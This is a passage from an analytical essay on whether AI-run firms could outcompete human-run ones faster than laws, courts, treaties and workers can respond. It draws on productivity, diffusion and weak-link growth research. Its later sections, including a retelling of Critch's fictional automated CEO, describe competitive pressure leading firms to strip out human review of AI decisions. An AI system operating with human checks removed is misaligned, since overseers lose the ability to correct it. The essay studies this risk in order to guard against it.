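The argument so far has assumed that better firms gain on worse ones. In manufacturing, they do so surprisingly slowly. *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth* (Dosi, Moschella and colleagues, 2015) studied about 36,000 firms in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States between 2000 and 2007. It split each industry's productivity growth into the part that came from firms improving internally and the part that came from more productive firms gaining share from less productive ones. In the median industry, the change in shares contributed 10% of productivity growth in France, 9% in the United States, 6% in the United Kingdom and −1% in Germany. The negative figure means that employment moved slightly towards less productive firms.

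Dosi and colleagues also found that productivity accounted for between 14% and 19% of the variation in firms' sales growth, depending on the country, and nearly all of that came from changes in productivity. A firm grew about 0.2 percentage points faster in a year when it became 1% more productive than its rivals, but hardly any faster if it was already 1% more productive and stayed that way.

This is a problem for the two-type model, in which a better type keeps growing faster forever. If the same relationship held for large differences, a firm that doubled its productivity would get a one-time gain of about 15% in sales. To keep taking customers from human-run firms, AI-run firms would have to keep improving faster than them, rather than just stay more productive. They might well do so, given how fast AI has been improving.

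Other studies find weak selection too. *Corporate performances and market selection* (Bottazzi, Secchi and colleagues, 2010) found little or no connection between French and Italian firms' growth and their productivity or profitability. *Productivity dispersion and firm growth in Canada* (Yang, Cozzarin and Heinrich, 2025) found that firms of middling productivity expanded their fixed assets fastest. *Superstars or Super-Villains?* (2025) found that market share among surviving Indonesian firms moved towards the less productive ones, although the entry and exit of firms had the opposite effect.

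Dosi and colleagues could not reliably identify firms entering or leaving the market, which matters because the first AI-run firms may be new ones. Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri (2017), in *Growth and survival of the 'fitter'?*, studied newly founded American firms. They again found that markets rewarded changes in relative productivity, while profitability made a negligible difference. None of these studies includes a competitor whose workers can be copied. Productivity gaps within an industry are already large, often threefold in the United Kingdom, but a firm with very cheap copied workers could have a lead far outside the range in the data. The studies are therefore good evidence against assuming that ordinary competition works quickly, but weaker evidence about competition from AI.

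### Copying instead of growing

If most improvement happens inside existing firms, most of the switch to AI might happen there too, with firms copying successful rivals instead of losing customers to them. The productivity studies don't show how common such copying is, because they count it together with a firm's own inventions and learning. Research on how innovations spread gives a better idea of how fast copying happens.

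The economist Edwin Mansfield, whose work Metcalfe reviews, followed 12 important innovations in four industries. On average, five to ten years passed before half the firms in an industry had adopted an innovation. Adopters then took a long time to use it throughout the firm. Of 30 American railways that switched to diesel engines, more than 70% took over eight years to complete the change, and 10% took over fourteen.

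Mansfield found that the profitability of an innovation and the capital it required accounted for about nine tenths of the differences in how fast firms adopted it. Adding the growth rate of the adopting firms, or the state of the business cycle, did not improve the explanation. With only 12 innovations, he could easily have missed a modest effect, and none of the industries grew nearly as fast as the rates considered here. But we would expect this result if managers adopt new methods because they are profitable, and do so as fast as they can learn about and install them.

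Imitation can spread a way of working through a whole population without any economic growth. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) simulates people who do creative work without AI, with AI as an assistant, or by letting AI do most of it. They compare results and tend to copy whoever does better. Letting AI do most of the work spreads until everyone does it, unless people interact mainly within separate groups. The pace depends on how much better one method is than another and how often people compare results. In a real economy, AI agents could compare results much more often than human managers do, so AI might speed up imitation even if growth does not.

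### Does selection get stronger in fast-growing economies?

History offers only mild tests of whether faster growth speeds up selection between firms. China's economy doubled every seven or eight years for about three decades, much faster than the world economy. *Growth, development, and structural change at the firm-level* (2020) reports that improvements within firms were particularly important to productivity growth there, so even very rapid growth did not make selection between firms the main source of change. The same paper cites research on Spain finding that booms brought in less productive firms because credit was easy to get. Growth can therefore weaken selection by letting firms survive that would otherwise fail. However, China was catching up with richer countries and could copy their methods, so it is an imperfect guide to growth driven by new technology.

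Grubler found that the average speed of change in the United States has tended to rise since 1800, with large swings. He thinks this is because more technologies are spreading at once, and that individual technologies don't spread faster than they used to, other things being equal. A lot could therefore change in a short time without any single takeover becoming shorter. He did find that countries that were late to adopt cars or railways adopted them faster, which he attributes to learning from the pioneers.

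Rapid change could even stop a takeover before it is complete. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, argues that institutions suited to one level of technology have little time to spread today, because the technology soon changes and favours others. In the model, a type that grows 50% faster than its rivals goes from 10% to only 13.6% of the economy while its rivals double once. If new technology then favours another type, the first loses this gain. Assadi expects competition to have more lasting effects if technological change eventually slows down.

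This protects human-run firms less than it may seem to. Being fast and cheap to copy would probably help AI-run firms at almost any level of technology, so their advantage over human-run firms should keep adding up as technology advances. The most successful design for an AI-run firm could still change many times along the way.

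## Which human responses speed up, and which do not?

If AI-run firms take over sooner in a faster economy, people have less calendar time in which to respond. Their response time is the time they need to notice a change, decide what to do about it and act. Dividing it by the doubling time shows how much the economy grows in the meantime:

doublings passed during a response = response time / doubling time

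| Response time | Economy doubles every 20 years | Every 4 years | Every year | Every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 years | 0.2 | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| 10 years | 0.5 | 2.5 | 10 | 40 |
| 30 years | 1.5 | 7.5 | 30 | 120 |

A government that serves a four-year term today leaves behind a world economy about 15% larger than the one it started with. If the economy doubled every year, it would grow sixteenfold during the same term. (The largest numbers in the table are only arithmetic, since no economy could keep growing for 120 doublings.)

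The ratio of response time to doubling time stays the same if responses speed up as much as growth does. When the doubling time falls from 20 years to one, a response that used to take four years has to take 73 days. Whether that is possible depends on what people were doing during the four years.

### Laws, treaties and court cases

The European Union's AI Act shows how long a large new law can take. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The EU adopted it in June 2024, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), and it entered into force that August. Its central obligations concern "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and companies were due to comply from 2 August 2026. The EU then postponed these obligations to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone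 systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, according to the Council of the EU's press release *Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026). If those dates hold, the high-risk rules will start to apply 6.6 to 7.3 years after the Commission proposed the Act.

At least half of that time falls after the Act entered into force. Companies need technical standards that explain how to comply, and the postponement gives the EU's standardisation committee time to publish them (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now*, 2026). Enforcement also has to wait until each member state has set up an authority to do it. Counting only the time legislators needed to pass the Act would therefore miss much of the response.

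The law that postponed the rules passed much faster. The Commission submitted its proposal on 19 November 2025 and the European Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council amending Regulations* (2026). According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the law entered into force on 27 July. That was just over eight months after the proposal and six days before the old deadline. Giving companies more time is easier than agreeing what they must do, so this doesn't show that the EU could have written the AI Act in eight months. But from December 2026 the same law also bans AI systems that generate nude images of real people, so the EU can evidently impose a narrow new prohibition within about a year.

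International agreements can take much longer. In 2013 the member countries of the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to discuss weapons that select and attack targets without a human operator, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Experts first met for four days in May 2014, according to UN Geneva's *United Nations Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Concludes* (2014). The Japan Times (2021) reported that a review conference in 2021 ended without progress after Japan, the United States and others blocked moves towards binding rules. Two years later the member countries gave an expert group a new mandate, and it adopted its report on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript.

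On 21 November 2026, thirteen years after the original decision, the member countries agreed to develop rules within two years. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that they left open whether the rules would be legally binding. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, but large arms producers including Russia, the United States and Israel opposed them, and the convention requires all 128 members to agree. Meanwhile, armies have been using autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. Even if negotiators meet their deadline, the text will have taken fifteen years, and governments may then need to ratify it.

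Courts are also slow in complicated cases. In October 2020, the US Department of Justice sued Google over its dominance of internet search. A judge ruled in August 2024 that Google had broken the law. The judge decided on remedies in September 2025, almost five years after the suit began and before any appeal.

These response times look very different once the economy speeds up:

| Response | Calendar time | Doublings at 20 years each | At 1 year each | At 3 months each |
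|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU law postponing the high-risk rules, proposal to entry into force | 8 months | 0.03 | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| EU AI Act, proposal to entry into force | 3.3 years | 0.16 | 3.3 | 13 |
| Google search case, suit to remedies | 4.9 years | 0.24 | 4.9 | 19 |
| EU AI Act, proposal to first high-risk rules | 6.6 years | 0.33 | 6.6 | 26 |
| Autonomous weapons, first mandate to agreement on drafting rules | 13 years | 0.65 | 13 | 52 |
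| New entrants replace half the workforce | 20 years | 1 | 20 | 80 |

These examples are prominent and contentious, so they are probably slower than the typical law or lawsuit. But AI-run firms taking over most of an economy would also be contentious. In the previous section's example where only AI-run firms speed up, their share rises from 10% to 90% in 6.7 years, about as long as the EU is taking to apply its first high-risk rules.

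The last row assumes that careers last forty years and that people start and finish them at a steady rate. New entrants then replace 2.5% of the workforce each year, however fast the economy grows.

### Why workers can take a generation to adjust

Generational replacement matters because people already in work don't always move to the jobs that a new technology creates. *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions* (Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar, 2024) compares two periods in which American workers had to adjust to new technology. The first began in 1900, when factories were adopting electricity and later assembly lines, and the second began in 1980, as information and communications technology (ICT) spread.

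The economists estimated how exposed each occupation was to the new technology. For 1900 they used the share of its workers employed in manufacturing, and for 1980 how much its workers' industries spent on ICT. They then used census data on men aged 16 to 64 to see whether employment grew faster in the more exposed occupations over the next forty years.

After 1900, employment in the exposed occupations responded within two decades. After 1980, pay in the exposed occupations rose quickly during the first ten years, but employment began to follow only after 2000. Over the forty years from 1980, employment responded half as strongly to exposure as it had in the earlier period. The order of events suggests that employers did not cause the delay. If they had been slow to adopt computers, pay would have risen slowly too, but they were offering more money long before many extra workers arrived.

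Most of the difference came from older workers. After 1900, the response among men under 30 was only 21% larger than among men aged 30 to 64. After 1980, it was 124% larger, and the older men's response was too small to distinguish from zero. The expansion of ICT-intensive occupations depended almost entirely on younger workers. Adão and colleagues found a similar gap between young and old in all 17 developed countries for which they had recent data. An earlier paper of theirs, *Technological Transitions with Skill Heterogeneity Across Generations*, found that training also responded strongly among younger generations and weakly among older ones.

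Their explanation is that the jobs created by ICT required skills that other workers did not have. They described each occupation by its mix of manual, routine and cognitive tasks and measured how far apart these mixes were. The factory jobs expanding in 1900 resembled the work that many people were already doing, while the jobs expanding in 1980 were much less like the rest. This comparison involves some guesswork, because comprehensive task descriptions do not exist for 1900 and they had to apply modern ones. They also can't entirely rule out that changing jobs was simply easier in 1900, although many workers then had to move from the countryside to a city.

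Adão and colleagues built a model to show why this makes the transition slow. A new technology raises pay in the jobs that use it. Workers with suitable skills move at once, which stops pay rising further. If few existing workers have the skills, pay rises more and stays high for longer, so young people have a stronger incentive to train for those jobs. But each year's entrants are only a small part of the workforce, and employment shifts only as they replace the people who retire. The model closely reproduces what happened after 1980 if existing workers cannot move at all. If a 1% rise in relative pay instead drew 3% more labour into the new jobs, the welfare loss from slow adjustment would be a third smaller.

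Faster economic growth doesn't speed up the replacement of older workers by younger ones. If careers last 40 years, half the workforce turns over during a doubling that takes 20 years, 2.5% during one that takes a year, and 0.6% during one that takes three months. A society that relied on new generations to adjust would do almost all of its adjusting after the transition was over.

Retraining existing workers could be quicker, and AI tutors might make it quicker still. But if the economy doubles every year, a three-year course spans three doublings, so a student who chose it for the jobs available at the start would graduate into an economy eight times larger. By then, AI might also be able to do those jobs. Workers in the 1980s faced more stable demand for their skills, because employers who wanted computer skills in 1985 still wanted them in 2005.

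AI might also make it harder for new workers to become skilled. Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026) point out that junior work is valuable partly because it teaches people to do senior work. If AI takes over junior tasks, fewer people get the experience that senior jobs require. New generations could then be less able to adjust than the ones they replace.

The speed of the change also affects how much it hurts workers. If an occupation shrinks by 2.5% a year, employers can leave retirees' jobs unfilled, and nobody needs to be laid off. If it shrinks by half in two years, retirements account for only about a tenth of the reduction, and the other workers who leave have to find new work mid-career. This is one way the costs of a transition could rise with its speed, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests, though that paper doesn't estimate how steeply. *Labour reallocation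 and production-network recomposition in the green transition* (2026), which models the shift away from fossil fuels, offers some support. In its model, unemployment during the transition was substantially higher when workers moved between sectors more slowly. It could be worst for low- and medium-skilled workers, even though the model assumed that workers at every skill level moved at the same speed.

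### The twentieth century in ten years

To show what might happen to political decisions, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that the events of 1925 to 2025 took place ten times faster, in the decade after 1925. Astronauts land on the Moon in 1929. The Second World War lasts about seven months and ends with atomic bombs that the United States took about three months to develop. Later, thirty newly independent countries write constitutions within a year. The United Nations, the World Bank, NATO and the forerunner of the European Union are all founded in less than eight months.

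If events moved ten times faster, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted about 31 hours instead of thirteen days. Many of President Kennedy's advisers at first favoured an air strike, and it took them several days to settle on a naval blockade. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the discussions, later wrote that a decision made in 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". This is one participant's judgment about something that didn't happen, and delay was also dangerous because Soviet crews were getting the missiles ready. But it is a plausible example of people reaching a better decision because they had several days to argue about it.

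Advisers who could think and negotiate ten times faster would get through the same arguments in 31 hours. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to help speed up people's decisions, perhaps a great deal, but by less than technology speeds up.

Another concern is whether institutions can learn from mistakes quickly enough. They often improve by trying a policy, seeing what goes wrong and trying again. Suppose each attempt takes four years. At today's growth rate, a government can make five attempts in the time the economy takes to double. If the economy doubles every year, it grows sixteenfold during a single attempt, and the results may describe conditions that no longer exist.

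### How emergencies speed things up

When governments think they have to, they can act much faster than the EU did on AI. The British government introduced its Coronavirus Bill on 19 March 2020, and it became law six days later. American regulators authorised their first COVID-19 vaccine on 11 December 2020, eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. The fastest earlier vaccine, against mumps, took about four years to develop. Predictions based on past response times would have been badly wrong in both cases.

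Much of the vaccine's speed came from overlapping steps that companies normally take one after another. Governments ordered doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, so manufacturers could build up production during the trials. This wastes money if a vaccine fails, but the money was trivial compared with the harm from waiting. A rich and fast-growing economy could afford to do the same in many other areas, for instance by preparing alternative sets of regulations and discarding most of them.

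Some of the remaining delays were only procedural. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a key meeting of advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took place almost a month after the trial results were announced. This may have been partly due to a rule that the agency must announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance. Congress could shorten that notice period. The FDA also wanted half the participants in a trial to have been observed for at least two months after their last dose, and changing the law would not make side effects appear sooner. If the economy doubles every three months, two months is two thirds of a doubling.

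The pandemic response also relied on slow work done earlier. In 2004, Congress had created the power to authorise medical products in an emergency, and scientists had worked on the vaccine technology for decades. The eleven months therefore measure how quickly a prepared system can react to a kind of threat it expected. No comparable body of law existed for AI when the EU began writing its Act.

Parliament moved quickly partly by skipping scrutiny. The House of Commons passed the Coronavirus Bill without a formal vote. MPs accepted this because the danger was obvious and most of the powers were temporary. The Act's main provisions would expire after two years, and MPs could vote every six months on whether to keep them. Temporary laws are a sensible way to act before anyone fully understands a problem, but they are less useful against a takeover that can't be reversed two years later.

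It also isn't clear that a legislature could work like this all the time. During the pandemic, politicians and officials put most other business aside. Their response is therefore good evidence of how quickly they can deal with their most urgent problem, but much weaker evidence of how many urgent problems they can handle at once. If each doubling of the economy keeps bringing as many problems as it does now, an economy that doubles every year will produce twenty times as many problems a year, and most of them could not be the top priority.

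Legislators might never give priority to a slow loss of human influence. In the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, each replacement of people by AI makes sense to whoever decides on it, so there may be no visible emergency comparable to full hospital wards. Legislators would have to recognise the problem from its early signs, which also takes time.

### How much can AI help?

AI could help governments notice problems sooner and prepare responses faster. American officials publish their first estimate of a quarter's output about a month after the quarter ends, so on average it describes conditions two and a half months earlier. If the economy doubled every three months, it would be almost twice as large as the estimate showed by the time anyone saw the figure. AI systems could produce estimates every day from payments, electricity use and other records. They could also draft laws, summarise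 thousands of responses to a consultation and look for loopholes.

How much this helps depends on the work that remains for people:

new response time = time that cannot shrink + (remaining time / speed-up)

Suppose a law takes four years, including six months of people debating, bargaining and voting. If AI does everything else a hundred times faster, the law takes about 6.4 months. In an economy that doubles every year, that still spans 0.54 doublings, compared with 0.2 for a four-year law today. Even infinitely fast AI could not get the total below six months. To match today's 0.2 doublings, the law would have to take 73 days, so people would have to cut the debating and bargaining by more than half.

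Governments could prepare in advance, as Congress did for medical emergencies. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend designing institutions for new problems early and removing bureaucratic obstacles that stop governments from using AI. They also want people to develop AI tools for forecasting and negotiation before the need is urgent. Preparation moves some of the slow work to a time when the economy is still doubling every 20 years. It seems to take so little effort that it is worth doing, though it works only for problems that someone has foreseen.

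The other way to shorten the human part is to hand it over to AI. A regulator could let an AI system write and enforce rules, with occasional human checks. The response would then keep pace with the economy, but it would no longer be human, and whether it protected people would depend on the system's goals. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that governments should keep some decisions slow on purpose, because people lose the ability to deliberate if they stop doing it. He also proposes protected budgets for institutions that work on long-term problems. The paper's estimates of how quickly human capacity would decay deserve little weight, because they come from a simulation that isn't based on data from real institutions. The argument about disuse is more persuasive, since a parliament that has spent ten years approving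 AI recommendations would probably be bad at spotting one it should reject.

### Lifespans, consent and deliberation

Most responses contain some work that could go much faster and some that could not:

| Response | What could speed it up | What could still hold it up |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing a problem | Continuous data, automated analysis | Harms that take time to appear |
| Writing regulations and standards | AI drafting, work in parallel | Testing in real use, disputes between affected groups |
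| Passing a law | Emergency procedures, preparation in advance | Debate and bargaining |
| Deciding a court case | AI document review, more judges | Each side's right to reply and appeal |
| Agreeing a treaty | Fewer parties, majority voting | Governments that refuse to agree |
| Retraining workers | AI tutors, financial support | Practice, skills that do not transfer |
| Replacing a generation | Earlier retirement | The length of working lives |

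Consent has no natural duration. The negotiations in Geneva went on for thirteen years because some governments didn't want binding rules, and under the convention any of them could block an agreement. Better drafting tools would not have changed that. Faster growth might make governments more willing to compromise, because they could see the weapons improving between meetings. It might equally make them less willing, if each expected to be ahead soon.

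Countries can reach an agreement sooner if fewer of them have to consent. When talks under the same convention failed to produce a ban on anti-personnel landmines, Canada invited willing countries to negotiate one separately in October 1996. They signed a treaty fourteen months later, but the United States, Russia and China did not join. The News International reports that some observers now want states to consider a separate process for autonomous weapons. It would probably be faster, but the countries most likely to build the weapons could stay out. A treaty to slow down competition between AI-run economies would have the same problem, and the countries that stayed out would gain share.

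Deliberation takes time, but people can choose what to deliberate about. A parliament that could debate only ten questions a year might choose ten general ones, such as who may own AI-run firms, and leave the details to officials or machines. A country could also hold elections more often. If the economy doubled every year, a one-year term would span one doubling instead of the four in a four-year term. But voters would have to judge a government on one year's experience, before many of its policies had any visible effect.

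Generational change is the hardest to speed up, and technological progress might even slow it down. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that AI could bring medical advances that greatly extend healthy life. If people then worked for eighty years instead of forty, new entrants would replace only 1.25% of the workforce each year. An economy that doubled every year would then double forty times before half its workers had been replaced.

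## Can the economy outrun the people and institutions it depends on?

The response times in the previous section look alarming because the economy doubles every year, or every three months, while people work at their usual pace. Perhaps no economy could outpace people by that much. Firms need people to sign contracts, grant permits and decide what is worth building. If production has to wait for them, the doubling time can't fall far below human response times. This objection is hard to dismiss because it applies even if AI is extremely capable.

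### Weak links

Suppose a firm takes ten days to fill an order. Machines do eight days of the work, and people spend the other two checking it. If AI made the machines' part instant, the firm would fill an order in two days, five times as fast. However good the AI became, the two days of checking would limit the gain to fivefold, just as debate and bargaining limited how fast a law could pass.

Economists call the slow steps in a process weak links. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of inverting a matrix, a standard calculation in science and engineering. Computers do it very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

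Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the idea to the whole economy. In their model, output depends on many tasks, and a number σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task can make up for a shortage of another. They assume that σ is 0.3, which makes substitution difficult. If AI became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of all costs, total output would be multiplied by

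(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

The results are surprisingly small. Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, and infinitely productive software would raise total output by less than 1%. Doing the same for all cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third of the economy, would raise output by just under a fifth. Even at 80% of the economy, output would only double. (With σ at one half, it would rise fivefold, as in the firm's case.)

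This formula assumes that nobody moves to the tasks that remain. If all the freed workers and equipment moved there and were equally productive, the exponent would become 1 / (1 − σ) and the gains would be much larger:

| Share of the economy that AI automates | Growth in output if nobody moves | Growth in output if everyone moves |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.2-fold (0.3 doublings) | 1.8-fold (0.8 doublings) |
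| 80% | 2-fold (1 doubling) | 10-fold (3.3 doublings) |
| 95% | 3.6-fold (1.9 doublings) | 72-fold (6.2 doublings) |

A sudden change would probably start near the middle column, since workers can take decades to move into unfamiliar jobs.

Weak links limit how many times the economy can double, but not how quickly. If AI took over 80% of the economy within two years, output could double at least once in that time, then slow to the pace at which people improve the remaining work. Doublings would take fewer calendar years for a while, but perhaps not for all of the 3.2 doublings that a competitive transition needs if human-run output never falls.

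### How fast could a weak-link economy grow?

Jones and Tonetti expect growth to speed up because automation helps people produce new ideas, which lead to better machines and more automation. In one of their two simulations, machines keep improving as they have in American private business since 1950, and growth in output per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth per person then approaches 10% a year by 2040 and becomes infinite before 2060, unless people always have to do some of the essential tasks.

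The model's population grows by 1% a year, so total output in the first version still doubles about every 20 years in 2075. In the second version, it doubles about every seven years by 2040. A law that takes four years to pass would then span 0.6 doublings, compared with 0.2 today. This would be a real problem for legislators, but a much milder one than they would face if the economy doubled every year.

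These simulations rest on a shaky measurement. Jones and Tonetti measured how much work machines had already taken over by asking ChatGPT to list each industry's tasks and estimate when firms had automated them. They call this measurement "heroic". They estimate that in private business machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If the rate of automation ChatGPT estimated is twice the true rate, that figure falls to 0.1. The basic point about weak links still holds, but we should have little confidence in the dates.

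Critics think the human tasks will disappear sooner. *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, a doubling time of 2.6 years or less, because its author expects automation earlier than Jones considers. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the disagreement mainly to how seriously economists take production bottlenecks.

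AI might take over tasks from people especially early in AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI systems that help improve AI while the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stay fixed. In the model, some tasks always remain for people, but their share shrinks as AI improves. Progress can still accelerate without limit if that share shrinks fast enough and the amount of work AI gets out of each chip grows fast enough. Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. In 80% of them, AI's efficiency was a tighter constraint than the tasks left for people.

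The model leaves out any shortage of computing power for experiments. Tadepalli estimates AI's progress from software and research tasks of known length, and messier tasks may be harder to automate. Still, a small amount of remaining human work does not have to prevent explosive growth, as long as it keeps shrinking.

Jones also warns that weak links do not slow the dangers of AI the way they slow economic growth. A chain fails if a single link breaks, so an AI system that is superhuman only at software could help someone badly damage the financial system while the economy is still growing slowly.

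### AI as a normal technology

The best-known case for a slow transition is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the word does not imply that AI is unimportant. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

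*Lab vs. Life*, an account of the essay that both authors checked in draft, explains their reasoning. Researchers invent a method, developers turn it into products, people adopt the products, and organisations then change their procedures, rules and habits. The earlier stages depend on lessons from the later ones, so developers can't finish the work in a laboratory. The chess program AlphaZero became superhuman after a few hours of playing itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because they had to learn on real roads. A tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

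Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that people will keep supervising AI, mostly because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. They think regulation can and should add to this commercial pressure. Their reasoning is sensible while a firm's AI systems make more mistakes than its staff, but once AI makes fewer mistakes than the people checking it, the same commercial pressure would discourage supervision. *Lab vs. Life* therefore describes the forecast as partly a prediction about technology and partly a choice to resist the temptation to remove human supervision.

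In November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan updated their position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, written with Rishi Bommasani. The three expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, though they see a growing gap between its performance on easily checked tasks and on open-ended ones. They still think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast society transforms.

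Kapoor and colleagues place themselves between people who expect superintelligence to remove every bottleneck and people who treat existing institutions as fixed. In drug development, AI might find promising drugs very quickly, but clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues think the analysis should start there, by asking whether regulators could safely make trials faster, for example by replacing some of the testing with computer simulation. The speed of human institutions is therefore partly a policy choice, and even people who take the bottlenecks seriously may want to remove some of them.

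### What businesses report in 2026

So far, businesses have adopted AI much faster than they have changed because of it. The US Census Bureau regularly asks them whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 25% of workplaces said yes, as did more than 60% of computing and publishing firms.

AI use has grown rapidly among large firms. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, shows that among firms with at least 250 employees, the share using AI rose from around 30% in February to around 40% in October. At that pace, AI use would take six or seven years to climb from 10% to 90% on the S-curve from the earlier discussion of competition, about half the time cars took to replace horses.

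In November 2025 the Bureau broadened its question from producing goods or services to any business function, so earlier figures are not comparable with later ones. Since October 2026 it has also called AI "Super Intelligence", following an executive order, and nobody knows how this has affected the answers. More importantly, a firm counts as a user even if its only use was one employee asking a chatbot to draft an email.

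Businesses report much smaller effects on their results:

- Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, surveyed 1,719 people for the consultancy McKinsey. Only 37% said that AI had contributed anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as a year earlier, although 80% said that it had made them more productive themselves.
- Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years.
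- Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports another Census question, about employment over the previous six months. In the winter of 2025–26, 95.7% of businesses said that AI had not changed how many people they employed.

Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this if reorganisation is the slow step. *AI anxiety* points out that it took decades to redesign factories around electricity, and that the cost of preparing for a new technology can lower measured output before the benefits arrive. In the McKinsey survey, the organisations that gained most from AI, representing 6% of respondents, were more likely to have redesigned their work around it.

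The surveys are weaker evidence about what happens later. They cover existing firms, which have old procedures to replace and are almost all still run by people. A new firm that started with AI managers would have no old procedures to replace. Even a few such firms could matter a great deal if they grew quickly, but at first they would barely show up in surveys of the average business.

### Why firms might stop checking

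Critch imagines how competition could remove the human steps. A company appoints an automated chief executive, and at first the board meets with it regularly to check that its decisions match what the board wants. These meetings slow the company down while its rivals are getting faster, so the board tells the chief executive to make more decisions without meeting first. The chief executive warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway.

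Every other board does the same. They would all prefer to slow down together, but they fail to agree, and Critch suggests that antitrust law is one obstacle. Meanwhile, the most automated companies close deals faster and increasingly trade with one another. Eventually they can produce almost everything they need without the companies that still wait for people.

Critch's story is fiction, but companies have a real incentive to remove human steps, and it grows as AI speeds up other work and those steps start to limit growth. Suppose a company takes 100 days to plan and carry out an investment, including two days for the board's review. Skipping the review would save only 2% of the time, so a careful board would probably keep it. If AI does everything else a hundred times faster, the process takes about three days, two of which are the review. A rival that skips the review is then about three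 times as fast.

Similarly, in Jones and Tonetti's model, people become the scarce input as machines take over other work, and their wages rise. The tasks that remain are weak links that slow growth, but higher wages give firms more reason to automate them.

The longer a useful check takes, the more a board gives up by checking. If AI can summarise its decisions honestly and people can review them in an hour, the board might keep most of its control and give up little. If a proper review takes months of expert work, the pressure to skip it will be severe. Better tools for overseeing AI would therefore help people stay in charge even if the tools did nothing to slow AI down.

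### When does the brake hold?

Whether a human step survives depends mainly on whether a rival can do without it:

| Reason for the human step | Can a rival skip it? | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| AI cannot do the task | No | Better AI |
| The law requires it | Only by breaking the law or operating elsewhere | A new law, weak enforcement or foreign competition |
| Customers insist on it | Only by losing those customers | A large enough price difference, or customers that are AI-run firms themselves |
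| Managers prefer it | Yes | Ordinary competition |

A drug company cannot overtake its rivals by skipping trials if no country will let it sell an untested drug. Nor can a law firm replace its barristers if only people may argue in court. In cases like these, the economists are right that people and institutions can hold back an industry's growth. This constraint may even matter more as other industries speed up, because the slow industry then limits total output more.

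Critch's boards are in the last row. No law requires them to review each decision, and their customers may never find out whether they did. A cautious firm that keeps the review is at a disadvantage to rivals that drop it, so its caution will not slow the economy for long unless something forces those rivals to be cautious too.

Laws are stronger than habits but can still give way. If one country requires a person to approve each large investment and another does not, investors may move to the second. Legislators in the first country would then have to choose between losing business and dropping the rule. They could keep the rule more easily if they controlled access to a market that firms needed, or if other countries adopted the same rule.

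Customers may be the least dependable of these protections. Many people will probably pay extra for a human nurse or teacher, because the person is part of what they are buying. They are less likely to care who manages the steelworks that supplied their carmaker.

### Is a fast economy a sign of lost influence?

If production waits for people's decisions, it can move much faster than people only when fewer decisions depend on them. A large gap between the pace of the economy and the pace of people would then be a warning in itself. Someone who knew only that the economy was doubling every three months could infer that people no longer made most of the decisions in it.

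Moderate growth is not evidence that people have had to give up authority over decisions. China grew very fast for three decades while its officials, managers and households made the decisions. Copying richer countries helped, but growing that fast did not require these people to give up any authority.

Automating a task also doesn't always mean giving up a decision. Jones and Tonetti estimate that at least 87% of productivity growth in American private business since 1950 would not have happened if firms had automated no further tasks after that year. Combine harvesters replaced farm workers, and many of those workers lost their livelihoods, but farmers still decided what to plant.

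People can also make bigger decisions instead of more of them. An owner who approves one budget a year can approve a budget twice the size and let AI work out the details. Growth could then be very fast, because it wouldn't have to wait for the owner. But if the business doubles every year, half of it will be less than a year old at each approval. The owner keeps real influence only if they can understand the budget, refuse it and reverse last year's mistakes, and all three get harder as more happens between approvals.

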